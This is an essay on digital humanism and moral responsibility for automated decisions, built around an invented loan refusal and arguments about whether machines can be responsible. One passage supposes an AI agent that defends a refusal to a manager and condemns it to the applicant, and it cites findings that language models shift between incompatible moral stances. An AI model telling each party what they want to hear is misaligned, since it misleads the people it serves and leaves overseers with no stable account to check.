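# Digital humanism and responsibility for automated decisions

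## What digital humanism is, and what it means to be responsible for a decision

Digital humanism is a philosophical and political programme for governing digital technology. Its supporters hold that technology should serve human purposes, that machines are tools, and that people remain responsible for what automated systems do. The programme took its present form in Munich and Vienna in the late 2010s. It is relevant wherever software determines the outcome of something that matters to a person, such as a benefit claim, a job application or a loan application.

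In the textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2024), Julian Nida-Rümelin and Klaus Staudacher define humanism as an idea of what it is to be human, together with a practice that comes as close to that idea as possible. Digital humanists use the word in a sense less tied to a period than its historical meanings, which include the circle around Petrarch in early Renaissance Italy and the classical learning that Wilhelm von Humboldt promoted in Germany some centuries later. Central to Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher's account is authorship, a person's capacity to shape their life and actions by weighing reasons. They define reason as the ability to weigh the considerations for and against an action, belief or attitude, and freedom as the possibility of following the reasons that prove stronger. On their account, people are responsible because, and to the extent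 that, they have both.

Their example is a man who has promised to help a friend move house. He has a reason to turn up even if he no longer feels like it on the day. If his mother falls seriously ill and needs him that weekend, he has a stronger reason to stay with her. In an ordinary case like this, authorship means weighing the promise against the illness and acting on the result.

### Origins

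Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher who once served as state minister for culture in the German government, had used the phrase "digital humanism" in talks for years before he wrote a book about it with Nathalie Weidenfeld, a film theorist. The German edition appeared in 2018 and won the Bruno Kreisky prize as the best political book of that year. In the preface to the English edition, *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) describe two existing strategies of digital transformation, a market-driven one that they associate with the United States and a state-controlled one that they associate with China, and they want a third. They call their position friendly to technology, and they distance themselves from both people who expect machines to destroy humanity and people who expect machines to save it. They say they oppose what they "somewhat simplistically" call Silicon Valley ideology,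 the hope that engineers can build a self-improving, hyper-rational intelligence and thereby a digital paradise. They also argue that machines cannot be authors of anything, and the next section takes up those arguments.

The other founding text came mainly from computer scientists. In April 2019 Hannes Werthner, a professor at Vienna's technical university (TU Wien), and his colleagues held a two-day workshop with over 100 participants from universities, public bodies, civil society and business. Werthner writes in the textbook that they chose the name to recall humanism and the Enlightenment, and he cites Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's book there. They also had in mind the example of the Vienna Circle, a group that met in the early twentieth century to discuss what modern science meant for people's understanding of the world.

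The result was the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Lee et al., 2019). Its 32 authors include Edward Lee of Berkeley, Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council, but not Nida-Rümelin or Weidenfeld. The manifesto opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the founder of the Web, that "the system is failing", and lists monopolies, online extremism, filter bubbles and surveillance as symptoms. Of its eleven principles, six concern research, professional practice and education. The other five call for technology that promotes democracy and inclusion, for privacy and free speech, for regulation after broad public debate, for intervention against technology monopolies, and for human decision-making where human rights are at stake.

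The Manifesto has since gained considerable support in Vienna. By September 2024 it was available in nine languages and had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2024), an event report from CAIML, TU Wien's centre for artificial intelligence. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), whose managing director co-wrote the Manifesto, opened calls for research projects in 2020 and 2023, according to its *Digital Humanism*. TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism* lists a UNESCO Chair in 2023 and a doctoral college in 2024. In June 2026 four universities in the city announced a joint Center for Digital Humanism Vienna. They planned to set up a limited company for it on 1 July and start work in the autumn, with the researchers staying at their own universities, according to WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026). The project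 has a ten-year term and a first target of about one million euros a year in research funding, according to *Orientierung in turbulenter Zeit* in the Austrian magazine News.

Local politicians use the term too. In a City of Vienna press release, *Neues Center for Digital Humanism Vienna stärkt Wien als internationale Hauptstadt* (APA-OTS, 2026), Stefan Gara of the NEOS party explains digital humanism as the view that humans remain the final authority in the age of artificial intelligence. The title calls Vienna the movement's "international capital", but that is the city's own claim and would need evidence from elsewhere.

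### The clause on decisions

Only one of the eleven principles deals directly with automated decisions. Werthner, Lee and colleagues write that decisions which could affect individual or collective human rights "must continue to be made by humans". They add that decision makers must be responsible and accountable, and that automated systems should support human decision-making, not replace it.

One can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. A bank could let software refuse loans with no employee involved and still accept full responsibility for every refusal. People would then answer for decisions they had not made. Or an employee could sign each refusal although nobody at the bank could explain it to the customer, so that a person had decided, at least formally, but nobody could properly answer for the decision. The demand that systems only support people also does not specify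 how much a person may rely on that support.

The scope of the clause is not fully settled, because almost any official or commercial decision has some potential to affect human rights. A bank, for instance, violates a human right if it refuses people loans because of their ethnic origin, even though nobody has a human right to a loan. A plain-language version of the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, which Werthner and colleagues credit to the EU-funded project EUDHIT, covers only decisions that can "seriously affect" rights, with policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare as examples. It still requires people to stay in charge of such decisions and answer for them, with systems only providing support. But where the original requires people to make the decision, this version says it must not be left "entirely to machines". Staudacher's *Digital humanism*, a short statement of the position,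 similarly says that algorithms must never make ethically relevant decisions "(solely)" by themselves. Under the original wording, a loan officer has to make the decision. Taken alone, the words "entirely" and "solely" require only that a person plays some part. The plain-language version requires more, since people must stay in charge, but it does not explain what a loan officer would have to do to be in charge.

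### Kinds of responsibility

An invented case will help to separate the different meanings of "responsible". Anna applies to her bank for a loan of 10,000 euros. Software calculates a score from her data, and the bank rejects her application because the score is below its cut-off. The score is low because her credit record includes an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name.

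| Kind | What it is | Who or what might hold it in Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having helped to bring an outcome about | The false entry, the software, the manager who set the cut-off, the employee who sent the letter |
| Moral responsibility | Being a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for reasons because of what one did | An employee who noticed the mix-up and let it pass |
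| Role responsibility | Having a task that comes with a position | The head of lending, whose job includes the quality of credit data |
| Accountability | The duty to explain and justify conduct to others who can question it and impose consequences | The bank, towards Anna and towards its supervisory authority |
| Liability | The legal duty to compensate or be punished, with or without moral fault | The bank or the credit bureau, if the law makes it pay for Anna's loss |

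Things as well as people can be causally responsible. A storm can be causally responsible for a power cut, but nobody blames it. Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher explain the step from causal to moral responsibility with two incidents on a bus. In one, the driver brakes hard, and a passenger loses her balance, falls on her neighbour and hurts him. In the other, she drops onto him on purpose and causes the same injury. People describe the fall only by its physical causes. They expect an explanation and, if possible, a justification for the deliberate drop, because it was an action and she had reasons for it. Digital humanists and their opponents agree that scoring software can be causally responsible for what happened to Anna, but they disagree about whether a machine could ever be morally responsible, as the passenger is for deliberately injuring her neighbour.

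Moral responsibility also differs from the duties that go with an office. Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher give the example of a government minister, who bears political responsibility for every decision of her ministry although she could not review them all. They call this largely a fiction that people maintain to keep public control effective. Similarly, the head of lending may have to explain the refusal to Anna, and may lose a promotion over it, even if she had never heard of Anna and had run her department with care. Conversely, a programmer who knew that the software confused people with the same name, and kept quiet, deserves blame even if nobody finds out and holds her accountable.

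Liability depends on what legislators and courts decide, which a later section covers. A law could oblige the bank to compensate Anna for any error in its data, however careful its staff had been, so a court order against the bank would not show that anyone there had acted wrongly. The bank might also owe Anna an explanation, even if no employee was to blame.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that blame depends on two conditions. The control condition requires that the person was able to influence what happened. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or ought to have known, what she was doing and what harm it might cause. An employee at Anna's bank who has no power to change a refusal fails the control condition. One who has that power, but has no sign that the debt is somebody else's, fails the knowledge condition. The second employee has no excuse, however, if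 a letter from Anna explaining the mix-up has been lying unopened on his desk for two weeks, because his ignorance is then his own fault.

Philosophers disagree about how much control a person must have to be blamed for an action. Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher hold that the person must have been free to refrain from both the action and the decision behind it. Critics of this view use a family of thought experiments that go back to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the version Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher discuss, a neurosurgeon monitors a woman's brain and can make sure that she decides as he wishes. She decides that way on her own, so he does not intervene. Many people judge that she is responsible, although she could not have decided otherwise.

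The two reply that her responsibility depends on when the surgeon would step in. If he would do so only after she had decided, she had a choice. If he steps in while she is still deliberating, the decision is his and she is not responsible for it. This reply is not quite conclusive, because in the puzzling case the surgeon never steps in and she deliberates without interference.

This dispute matters less for automated decisions than one might expect. Suppose the bank's software blocks approval of every application below the cut-off, including Anna's, and a loan officer who does not know this reads her file and refuses her out of prejudice. Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher can blame him because he was free to decide the other way. Frankfurt's followers can blame him because he would have refused her with or without the block. Neither side can claim that he controlled whether Anna got the loan.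 A person can control his own decision without controlling the outcome, and human oversight can protect people like Anna only if the overseer controls the outcome.

### Rules, learned models and agents

Whether anyone at the bank meets the two conditions depends partly on the kind of system the bank uses. The simplest kind follows fixed rules. For example, a programmer might write a rule that refuses anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40 per cent of income. In the textbook's chapter on methods, the computer scientists Clemens Heitzinger and Stefan Woltran note that such systems are easy to explain in principle, but that the explanations tend to become too complicated for people to follow when there are many rules. An employee could tell Anna which rule she had failed and which figure caused her to fail it.

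With a learned model, nobody writes the rule. Developers supply the records of past borrowers, including whether they repaid, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit those records reasonably well. The finished model may combine hundreds of details about an applicant in a way that no employee can put into words, which makes the knowledge condition harder to meet. People still shape the model's decisions. As Staudacher points out, programmers either write the rules themselves or specify the inputs and outputs from which a system develops them. The bank's staff also chose the records and the cut-off.

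An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that receives a goal and works out its own steps towards it, often by operating other software. Given Anna's application, an agent might retrieve her credit record, request her bank statements, run a scoring model and send the refusal. Such a system has what Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher call "weak autonomy", meaning that somebody outside sets the overriding goal and the system selects the means. They reserve "strong autonomy" for an agent that can set its own goals. The bank's staff may not know in advance which steps the program will take, so they can lose some control as well as knowledge.

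An automated decision is an outcome for a person that a computer system produces, wholly or largely, without a human judgement on the individual case. In decision support, the system advises a person whose job is to decide. The distinction depends on how the bank uses the software's output, not on how the software works. A crude 40 per cent rule can issue refusals that nobody reviews, while an elaborate agent may only draft a recommendation for a loan officer to examine. A bank can also combine the two, with the software approving the easy applications and an officer looking at the rest. The test is whether somebody forms a judgement about the particular applicant. If the officer signs forty refusals without opening a file, the bank has made forty automated decisions, even if its procedures classify them differently.

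### Two senses of "moral status"

Here, the moral status of an automated decision means whether a system's output counts as a decision for which someone can be praised or blamed. In philosophy, "moral status" most often refers to whether a being matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. These are separate questions. People can wrong a newborn baby, and most would add a dog, yet nobody blames either for what it does. Likewise, who owes Anna an answer doesn't depend on whether the bank could wrong its scoring software by deleting it.

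The two questions overlap in one case. If machines ever had all the mental powers of persons, Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher write, people would have to grant them human rights, and switching one off would be as bad as manslaughter. They also allow that, in some distant future, a machine might have the reason, freedom and autonomy that responsibility requires. A being with all of these capacities could presumably both be wronged and deserve blame, but a machine might have some of them without the others. A machine that could feel pain but not weigh reasons would be owed decent treatment by the bank, and it would bear none of the blame for what happened to Anna.

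## The digital humanist case that machines cannot be responsible

Digital humanists accept that software can cause harm, but they deny that it can deserve blame. The fullest argument for this is in the book by Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, who spread it over several chapters and illustrate it with scenes from science fiction films. Put in order, the steps are roughly these:

1. Someone is responsible for what they do only if they act on reasons that they have weighed.
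2. Weighing reasons requires understanding, intentions and freedom.
3. Computing systems only simulate understanding, intentions and freedom.
4. Therefore the outputs of computing systems are behaviour and not actions, and the systems are not responsible for them.

To show that machines cannot be responsible, it is enough to show that they lack one of the three capacities. A machine that understood nothing, for example, could not weigh reasons, however free it was. Anyone who wants to blame a machine has to show that it has all three. The conclusion is only about machines, so even if the argument is sound, it leaves open whether any person is responsible for what happened to Anna.

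### Acting on reasons

In one of the *Matrix* films, a computer program called the Oracle says that programs govern birds, the wind and the sunrise, and she thinks the same is true of people. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld reply that people, unlike birds, act rather than merely behave, because they can reflect on what they are doing and follow the better reasons.

Their examples of moral reasons are ordinary. A stranger's request for help is itself a reason to help. Promises and roles, such as being a parent or a teacher, also give people reasons to act. These reasons can conflict, as when a teacher must get her class out of a burning school while her own child is in the next room. The authors argue that no algorithm can weigh these reasons for her, a claim tested in a later section against systems that optimise a single score. They also hold that nobody can tell a justified request from an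 unjustified one without judging the person who makes it, recognising her motives and considering her interests. An employee who opens Anna's letter has to do this, because the letter could be honest, mistaken or a trick.

Taken literally, the demand that people must have weighed their reasons is too strict. The employee who left Anna's letter unopened for two weeks did not weigh any reasons, but he is still to blame. The digital humanist case requires only the weaker claim that a responsible person is able to weigh reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), an engineer's version of the same case against machines, notes that people blame someone who deceives a friend on purpose but not someone who injures a friend during an epileptic seizure. This contrast fits the weaker claim, which has wide support. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, agrees that morality and the law presuppose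 people who make choices and act for reasons, although he disagrees with many of his colleagues about what makes such choices free.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also require empathy, which is harder to defend. They write that a computer has no feelings, that benevolence takes some empathy, and that a computer can therefore at best simulate moral judgement. Their example is Ava, a robot in the film *Ex Machina*, who has learned to read faces and uses this to trick a man into freeing her. They compare her to "an intelligent autistic person" who understands feelings only from the outside. The comparison is wrong about autistic people, who have feelings of their own. It also weakens the argument, because autistic people are plainly responsible for what they do. If a person with an unusual or limited grasp of other people's feelings can be responsible, a lack of empathy alone cannot show that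 a machine is not.

### Freedom and chance

The authors hold that a person is free only if the result of her deliberation is still open when she begins it. A computer fails this test if its program determines each state from the previous one. They argue that a computer with a random element fails it too. Agent Smith, another program in the *Matrix* films, learns to copy himself into other systems and believes that he has become free. The authors argue that he is merely unpredictable, because his behaviour is produced by chance rather than deliberation.

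Large language models are a good test of this claim, because most of them use chance. As Keshet explains, such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score s for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. T is the "temperature", a setting that makes the probabilities more even the higher it is. The system then draws a token according to these probabilities, unless its operator sets it to always take the most likely one.

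Suppose a model is drafting the bank's reply to Anna, and at temperature 1 it gives "approved" a probability of 60 per cent and "refused" 40 per cent. If it always picks the most likely word, it approves her loan on every run. If it draws at random, it refuses her in about four runs out of ten. Halving the temperature squares the odds of approval, from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1, and it then refuses her in about three runs out of ten. The operator has changed Anna's chances, but nobody would say the model is now more or less free.

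Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are right about this, and most of their opponents would agree. But the point also creates a difficulty for people. If neither determined nor random choices are free, chance events in the brain would not make anyone free. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld answer that people follow reasons. Compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, accept this answer and add that following reasons may itself be a determined process.

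The authors reject compatibilism because they take it to mean that a person is free if she can do what she wants, wherever her wants came from. They object that someone who is the author of her life must also be able to set her own goals. This is a fair objection to a simple version of compatibilism, but there are other versions. In *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, Schlosser develops an account that covers the ability to choose differently as well as the ability to act differently. List also finds the classical version too weak and calls his own response "compatibilist libertarian".

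The most influential alternative comes from the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld mention its general position, semi-compatibilism, but do not explain it. Semi-compatibilists hold that determinism would leave responsibility intact even if it took away the ability to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza set two conditions:

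- The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. It has to register reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and there must be at least some possible situation in which it would lead the person to act on a good reason for doing something else.
- The process must be the person's own. She has to see herself as an agent whose choices have effects, and as someone whom others may fairly praise or blame for them.

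Suppose a loan officer reads Anna's file and refuses her. Fischer and Ravizza would ask what the same way of deciding would have produced if the file had contained proof that the debt was another woman's. If he would have recognised the proof as a reason to approve her, and could have acted on reasons like it, the process responds to reasons, even if his upbringing and the state of his brain determined his actual refusal. An officer with a compulsion to refuse everyone would not be responsible.

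Nida-Rümelin's own view of freedom is more complicated than the book suggests. In *Freiheit und Kausalität*, a lecture given in Berlin in 2007, he calls it a hybrid that belongs neither to compatibilism nor to the opposing camp. He argues that if scientists could predict all of a person's outward behaviour without mentioning her reasons, this would conflict with the everyday conviction that it matters what she considers before she acts. *Vernunft und Freiheit* (Sturma 2012) collects essays on Nida-Rümelin's related claim that reasons have effects in the world but cannot be reduced to deterministic causes.

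A compatibilist can reply that deliberation matters because it is one of the causes of a decision. If the officer had deliberated differently, he would have decided differently, and this remains true even if something determined how he deliberated. According to the *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, even Pereboom, who denies free will, holds that a person can deliberate rationally while believing that causes determine her actions.

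Nida-Rümelin has a second argument from prediction, which he takes from Karl Popper. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, he argues that if people worked like deterministic machines, one could in principle foresee their discoveries, which would then not be new. But a process can be determined without anyone being able to foresee its result. Often the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it, even though each of its steps is fully determined. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for working out whether any given program will ever stop.

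The compatibilist objection therefore shows that machines cannot be excused just because something determines their outputs, but it does not make any machine responsible. The scoring software that rejected Anna cannot respond to a letter. An AI agent that read her letter and withdrew the refusal would be responding to a reason, at least outwardly, but to be responsible it would also have to meet the second condition, which is to see itself as a fair target of blame.

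Keshet uses a view of this kind against machines. He writes that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning one's actions, not on indeterminism. He denies that language models do either, because their words mean nothing to them. Digital humanists could adopt this position and drop the disputed claims about open futures, but they would then have to rely on the claim that machines do not understand.

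### Simulation and realisation

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that a computer can imitate a mental state without having it, "even if that simulation were perfect". They mainly argue against behaviourism, the view that being in pain or in love is just behaving in certain ways. They write that if behaviourism were true, Apple's assistant Siri, which reacts as if it were worried or disappointed, would have feelings much like a person's, and a dental patient who forced himself to sit still would feel no pain.

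They also use a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees a blue sky, she learns for the first time what it is like to see blue. The authors conclude that no description of physical or digital states captures such experiences, and that the experiences are therefore not identical with those states.

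These arguments work against behaviourism, but few defenders of machine minds today are behaviourists. Many are functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its connections with other inner states. A functionalist can easily explain the dental patient. His pain is the inner state that the drill causes and that makes him want to pull away, even though he suppresses the wish. The next section covers functional accounts of agency.

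The thought experiment about Mary does not separate people from machines either. If it works, it shows that experience is not identical with brain states, but the authors accept that brain processes realise human experience. They would need a further argument that circuits cannot realise experience too.

Whether a simulation falls short of the real thing also depends on what it simulates. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a computer that simulates addition does add. Simulated pain may fall short of real pain, just as a simulated storm falls short of a real one. This is less obvious for weighing reasons, since that partly consists of working out what follows from what.

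In a late chapter, the authors allow that software might one day have mental states, and they say there is no principled argument that only biological material can support feelings, beliefs and decisions. Elsewhere, however, they write that only human beings can deliberate morally and that no AI will ever be a reliable friend. The concession is easier to defend than these claims, and it changes the conclusion from "machines cannot be responsible" to "no machine we know of is responsible".

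### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument that computers do not understand comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he asked his readers to imagine an English speaker who knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. She has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and she uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. She does not know that the people outside call some of the papers a story and others questions, or that they call her rules a program. Her answers are as good as a native speaker's, but she does not understand Chinese.

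In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin describes what a Chinese speaker does that the Chinese room does not. The speaker uses words to refer to things, pursues aims by saying them and forms expectations from what she hears. Philosophers call this directedness towards things intentionality. Keshet illustrates its absence with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but has not made a mistake. He thinks a language model's words are also about things only because people interpret them that way.

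Searle published the thought experiment together with several objections to it:

- The systems reply is that the woman is only one part of the room. The whole system of woman, rules and papers might understand Chinese although she does not, much as a speaker understands a sentence although none of her brain cells does. Searle answered that she could learn all the rules by heart and work outdoors. She would then be the whole system, and she would still understand nothing.
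- The robot reply is that symbols could acquire meaning if the program controlled a body with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the cameras would only supply more symbols.
- The brain simulator reply supposes that the rules copy the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain, cell by cell. Searle answered that copying the pattern of a brain's activity does not reproduce its power to cause understanding.

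Philosophers have not settled the matter. Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that if the woman understands nothing, then nothing in her head understands anything either, and supporters of the reply deny this. Many readers share his judgement about the room, which makes it a good counterexample to the claim that fluent conversation is enough for understanding. But the thought experiment does not show what a brain has that every possible computer lacks.

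In the Chinese Room argument, Searle assumed that computers have a syntax, meaning that they follow formal rules for handling symbols. He later denied even this, in a second argument that Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld endorse as "radical, simple, and true". A computer consists of parts in various electrical states, and a physicist can describe all of them without mentioning symbols, grammar or algorithms. People decide that a certain voltage stands for 1 and another for 0, so on this view a computer has a syntax only for those who use it.

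One common objection is that people cannot interpret a machine however they please. A chip counts as adding only if its states cause one another in a pattern that matches addition, and that pattern exists whether or not anyone observes it. Another common objection is that a physicist could describe a loan officer's brain in the same way and would find no symbols or reasons there. If this doesn't show that the officer has no reasons, the same kind of description cannot show that a computer has none.

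The second argument is also hard to reconcile with another claim in the same chapter. The authors say that computers follow algorithms and people do not, and they call this a central difference between the two. But if algorithms exist only in the eye of the user, a computer by itself does not follow any. The authors could reply that people build computers to match an algorithm, but then the difference lies partly in what people do with the machine.

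### Gödel's theorem

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also argue that nobody could build a complete simulation of human thinking. They use "weak AI" for the opposite view, that computers could in principle simulate all human thinking, and "strong AI" for the claim that there is no categorical difference between human thinking and computing. More commonly, "weak AI" means systems for particular tasks and "strong AI" means a general intelligence similar to human thinking, which is how Marsiske uses the terms in *Missing link*. Weak AI in Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's sense is close to a conjecture from the early days of the field, quoted in *Philosophy of AI*, that one can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

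They oppose weak AI because, if computers could simulate every human ability, it would be unclear how to tell human and artificial intelligence apart. This is hard to reconcile with their view that even a perfect simulation is not the real thing. If that view is correct, a computer could simulate every human ability and still understand nothing, so they could accept weak AI without accepting that any machine is responsible.

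They base their case against weak AI on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, it cannot prove every true sentence of arithmetic. They take this to mean that no algorithm can prove certain mathematical truths, but that people can often prove such truths without one. But the theorem is about one system at a time. Mathematicians can add a true sentence that the system cannot prove as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that sentence, but there will be another true sentence that it cannot prove.

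The authors infer that no algorithm could represent human thought as a whole, and they call the results of Gödel and his fellow logicians a "conclusive refutation" of weak AI. The classic argument for this step is by the British philosopher J. R. Lucas, whom Nida-Rümelin cites. Suppose a machine reproduces everything a certain mathematician can prove. Its output then corresponds to some formal system, and Gödel's method yields a sentence that this system cannot prove but that the mathematician can see is true. She can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine does not reproduce her thinking.

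Critics, beginning with the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, reply that she can see only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true. The machine can prove that too. To know that the sentence is true, she would have to know that the system is consistent, and a system that captured all of her mathematical thinking would presumably be far too complicated for her to check. It might not even be consistent, since people make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs. Gödel himself argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He believed the former but did not claim to have proved it.

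Nida-Rümelin also makes a technical mistake in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*. He writes that even first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", does not allow algorithms to write proofs, and he traces this to the incompleteness theorem. But before proving that theorem, Gödel had shown that first-order logic is complete, meaning that every valid formula in it has a proof. A program that checks all possible proofs in turn will therefore eventually find a proof of any valid formula. Alonzo Church and Turing did show in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether a formula is valid, so the search may go on forever if the formula is not valid.

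Even if Lucas was right that people have mathematical insights no machine can match, it would still be unclear what this has to do with responsibility. Most people could not construct a Gödel sentence, and a loan officer does not need to be able to in order to be responsible for refusing a loan.

### What recent progress changes

Some of the book's evidence has aged since 2018. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that any child can pick out the street sign in the picture puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, but that software fails because it only simulates perception. They also say that translation programs can never be perfect because software does not understand language, and that people are far better than software at recognising facial expressions. By 2026 AI systems could describe photographs in detail and translate long texts fluently, though they still made errors, as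 human translators do.

The authors treated such failures as signs that something was missing. When the chess computer Deep Blue occasionally blundered in positions a beginner would grasp, they thought the "most natural interpretation" was that it had understood nothing. But if failure is evidence against understanding, success must be at least some evidence for it.

The claim that even a perfect simulation is not the real thing does not depend on how well machines perform, so this progress does not refute it, and no performance, however good, could count against it. The authors allow that software might one day have a mind, so they need a way to recognise one other than by its performance. They say that resemblance to ourselves helps us to recognise mental states in people and other mammals, but they do not say which resemblances would matter in a machine.

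Their later statements about generative AI repeat the position without filling this gap. In *What is digital humanism*, Nida-Rümelin objects that people treat ChatGPT as if it understood their questions and gave well-meaning advice. He calls this animism, or seeing a soul in lifeless things. The Parmenides Foundation's *Parmenides Center for Digital Humanism* applies a similar label to the idea of software agents as responsible "e-persons". Nida-Rümelin also warns of the reverse error, in which people start to see themselves as digital machines and stop believing that they deliberate.

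In a joint interview with Staudacher from about 2023, he calls ChatGPT a "plagiarism machine" that pulls information from sources. This is a poor description of how language models work. They generate text by computing probabilities for the next token, although they can reproduce passages from their training data and some systems also search the web.

In the same interview, Staudacher argues that machines do not decide anything. He says the result of a real decision is not known in advance, whereas programmers or training have already fixed an algorithm's rules. But the result can be unknown even when the rules are fixed. A bank that gives an AI agent a thousand applications does not know which ones the agent will reject. Staudacher is more careful about the future and limits his claims to today's AI and to AI based on algorithms.

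Keshet avoids the problem with performance by arguing from how the models work. He writes that developers train them to predict the next token, which rewards statistical regularity rather than truth or understanding. So-called reasoning models write out intermediate steps or compare several answers before choosing one. In his view this is still not deliberation, because they select an answer by its likelihood, its consistency or an outside score, and do not recognise any reason as a reason. He adds that models which process both images and text often rely too heavily on the text and describe things that are not in the image.

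Keshet's description is partly out of date. He says that developers use sampling only after training, but they now also use it to train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and the developers reward the successful ones. More importantly, he describes the models in terms of tokens and probabilities, and we would not expect to find reasons at that level even if the models had them. A description of the loan officer's brain cells would not mention his reasons either. Keshet gives good grounds for doubting that present models understand, but he does not show that the way they are built rules out understanding.

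Some of the evidence against present systems can still be tested. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that people expect one another to have integrity, so that the motives in a person's life fit together. Someone who always says what his listener wants to hear lacks it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in language models, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than from one stable standpoint. It also warns that good answers to moral questions do not show that a system has moral understanding or concern. An agent that defended Anna's refusal when a manager asked about it, and condemned it when Anna asked, would have no stable view that anyone could hold it to. But developers might be able to correct this. A system with consistent views would pass the test of integrity, although Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would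 still say that it was only simulating those views.

### Other routes to the same conclusion

Several writers reach the same conclusion without relying on the book's arguments about freedom or Gödel. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) starts from the idea that people who make claims take on commitments, and that others track whether they honour them. A language model's outputs become part of this practice because people assess them, but the model neither tracks commitments nor takes them on, so accountability stays with people. Nagl argues from a Kantian position that the "autonomy" of AI is only sensor-directed automatism, which falls well short of ethical judgement.

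The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, took a similar position in *Mensch und Maschine* (2023). It held that machines do not act in the full sense and cannot bear responsibility, and that AI should extend human authorship, not reduce it. The two positions are not entirely independent, because Nida-Rümelin was a vice-president of the council.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two of its departments published in January 2025, also holds that only humans, not machines, are moral agents who make free decisions and accept their consequences. On its religious view, human intelligence belongs to a person whom God created as a unity of body and soul, so better engineering could never produce a responsible machine. By contrast, Staudacher's claims about algorithms and Keshet's about one family of models leave open whether a different kind of machine could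 be responsible.

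## The case for treating some machines as responsible agents

Some philosophers think that digital humanists set too strict a standard for responsibility. They argue that agency depends on what a system does and how its parts work together. Some add that people already blame companies, which have no brains of their own. Few claim that a machine has feelings or a mind like a person's.

### Agency at a chosen level of description

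At Oxford, Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, tried to describe moral agency without relying on minds at all. They argue that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first choosing a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer records. A buyer, a mechanic and an insurer may record quite different features of the same car, and all of them may be right. At a suitable level, an agent has three properties:

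- Interactivity: the agent and its surroundings act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes its state.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine that the British computer scientist Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes the matching move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played, and if it draws or wins, he adds more of the same colours. After enough games it stops losing. An observer can see Menace learn over a whole tournament, though not in a single game, and at the tournament level it counts as an agent. Someone who also looks inside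 the boxes sees only an operator following fixed instructions, so Menace no longer appears to adapt.

This makes agency depend on what the observer can see. Suppose Anna's bank retrains its scoring software every month. Anna, who sees only the decisions, could call the software an agent, but the programmer who reads the code could not. Floridi and Sanders accept this kind of result and add that some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. But if blame depended on the level, the bank could change who was to blame by keeping its code secret. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues against their conclusion by using the same method to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

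Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W, that monitor a patient, adjust her treatment and learn from the results. H kills her, whereas W cures her. One of the two is human, but an observer who records only the three properties can't tell which, so Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. They call an agent good if some measure of its conduct, such as the percentage of emails a spam filter sorts wrongly, stays within a limit people have set. If the bank set a limit of two wrongful refusals in a hundred, its software could count as good even though it had wrongly refused Anna.

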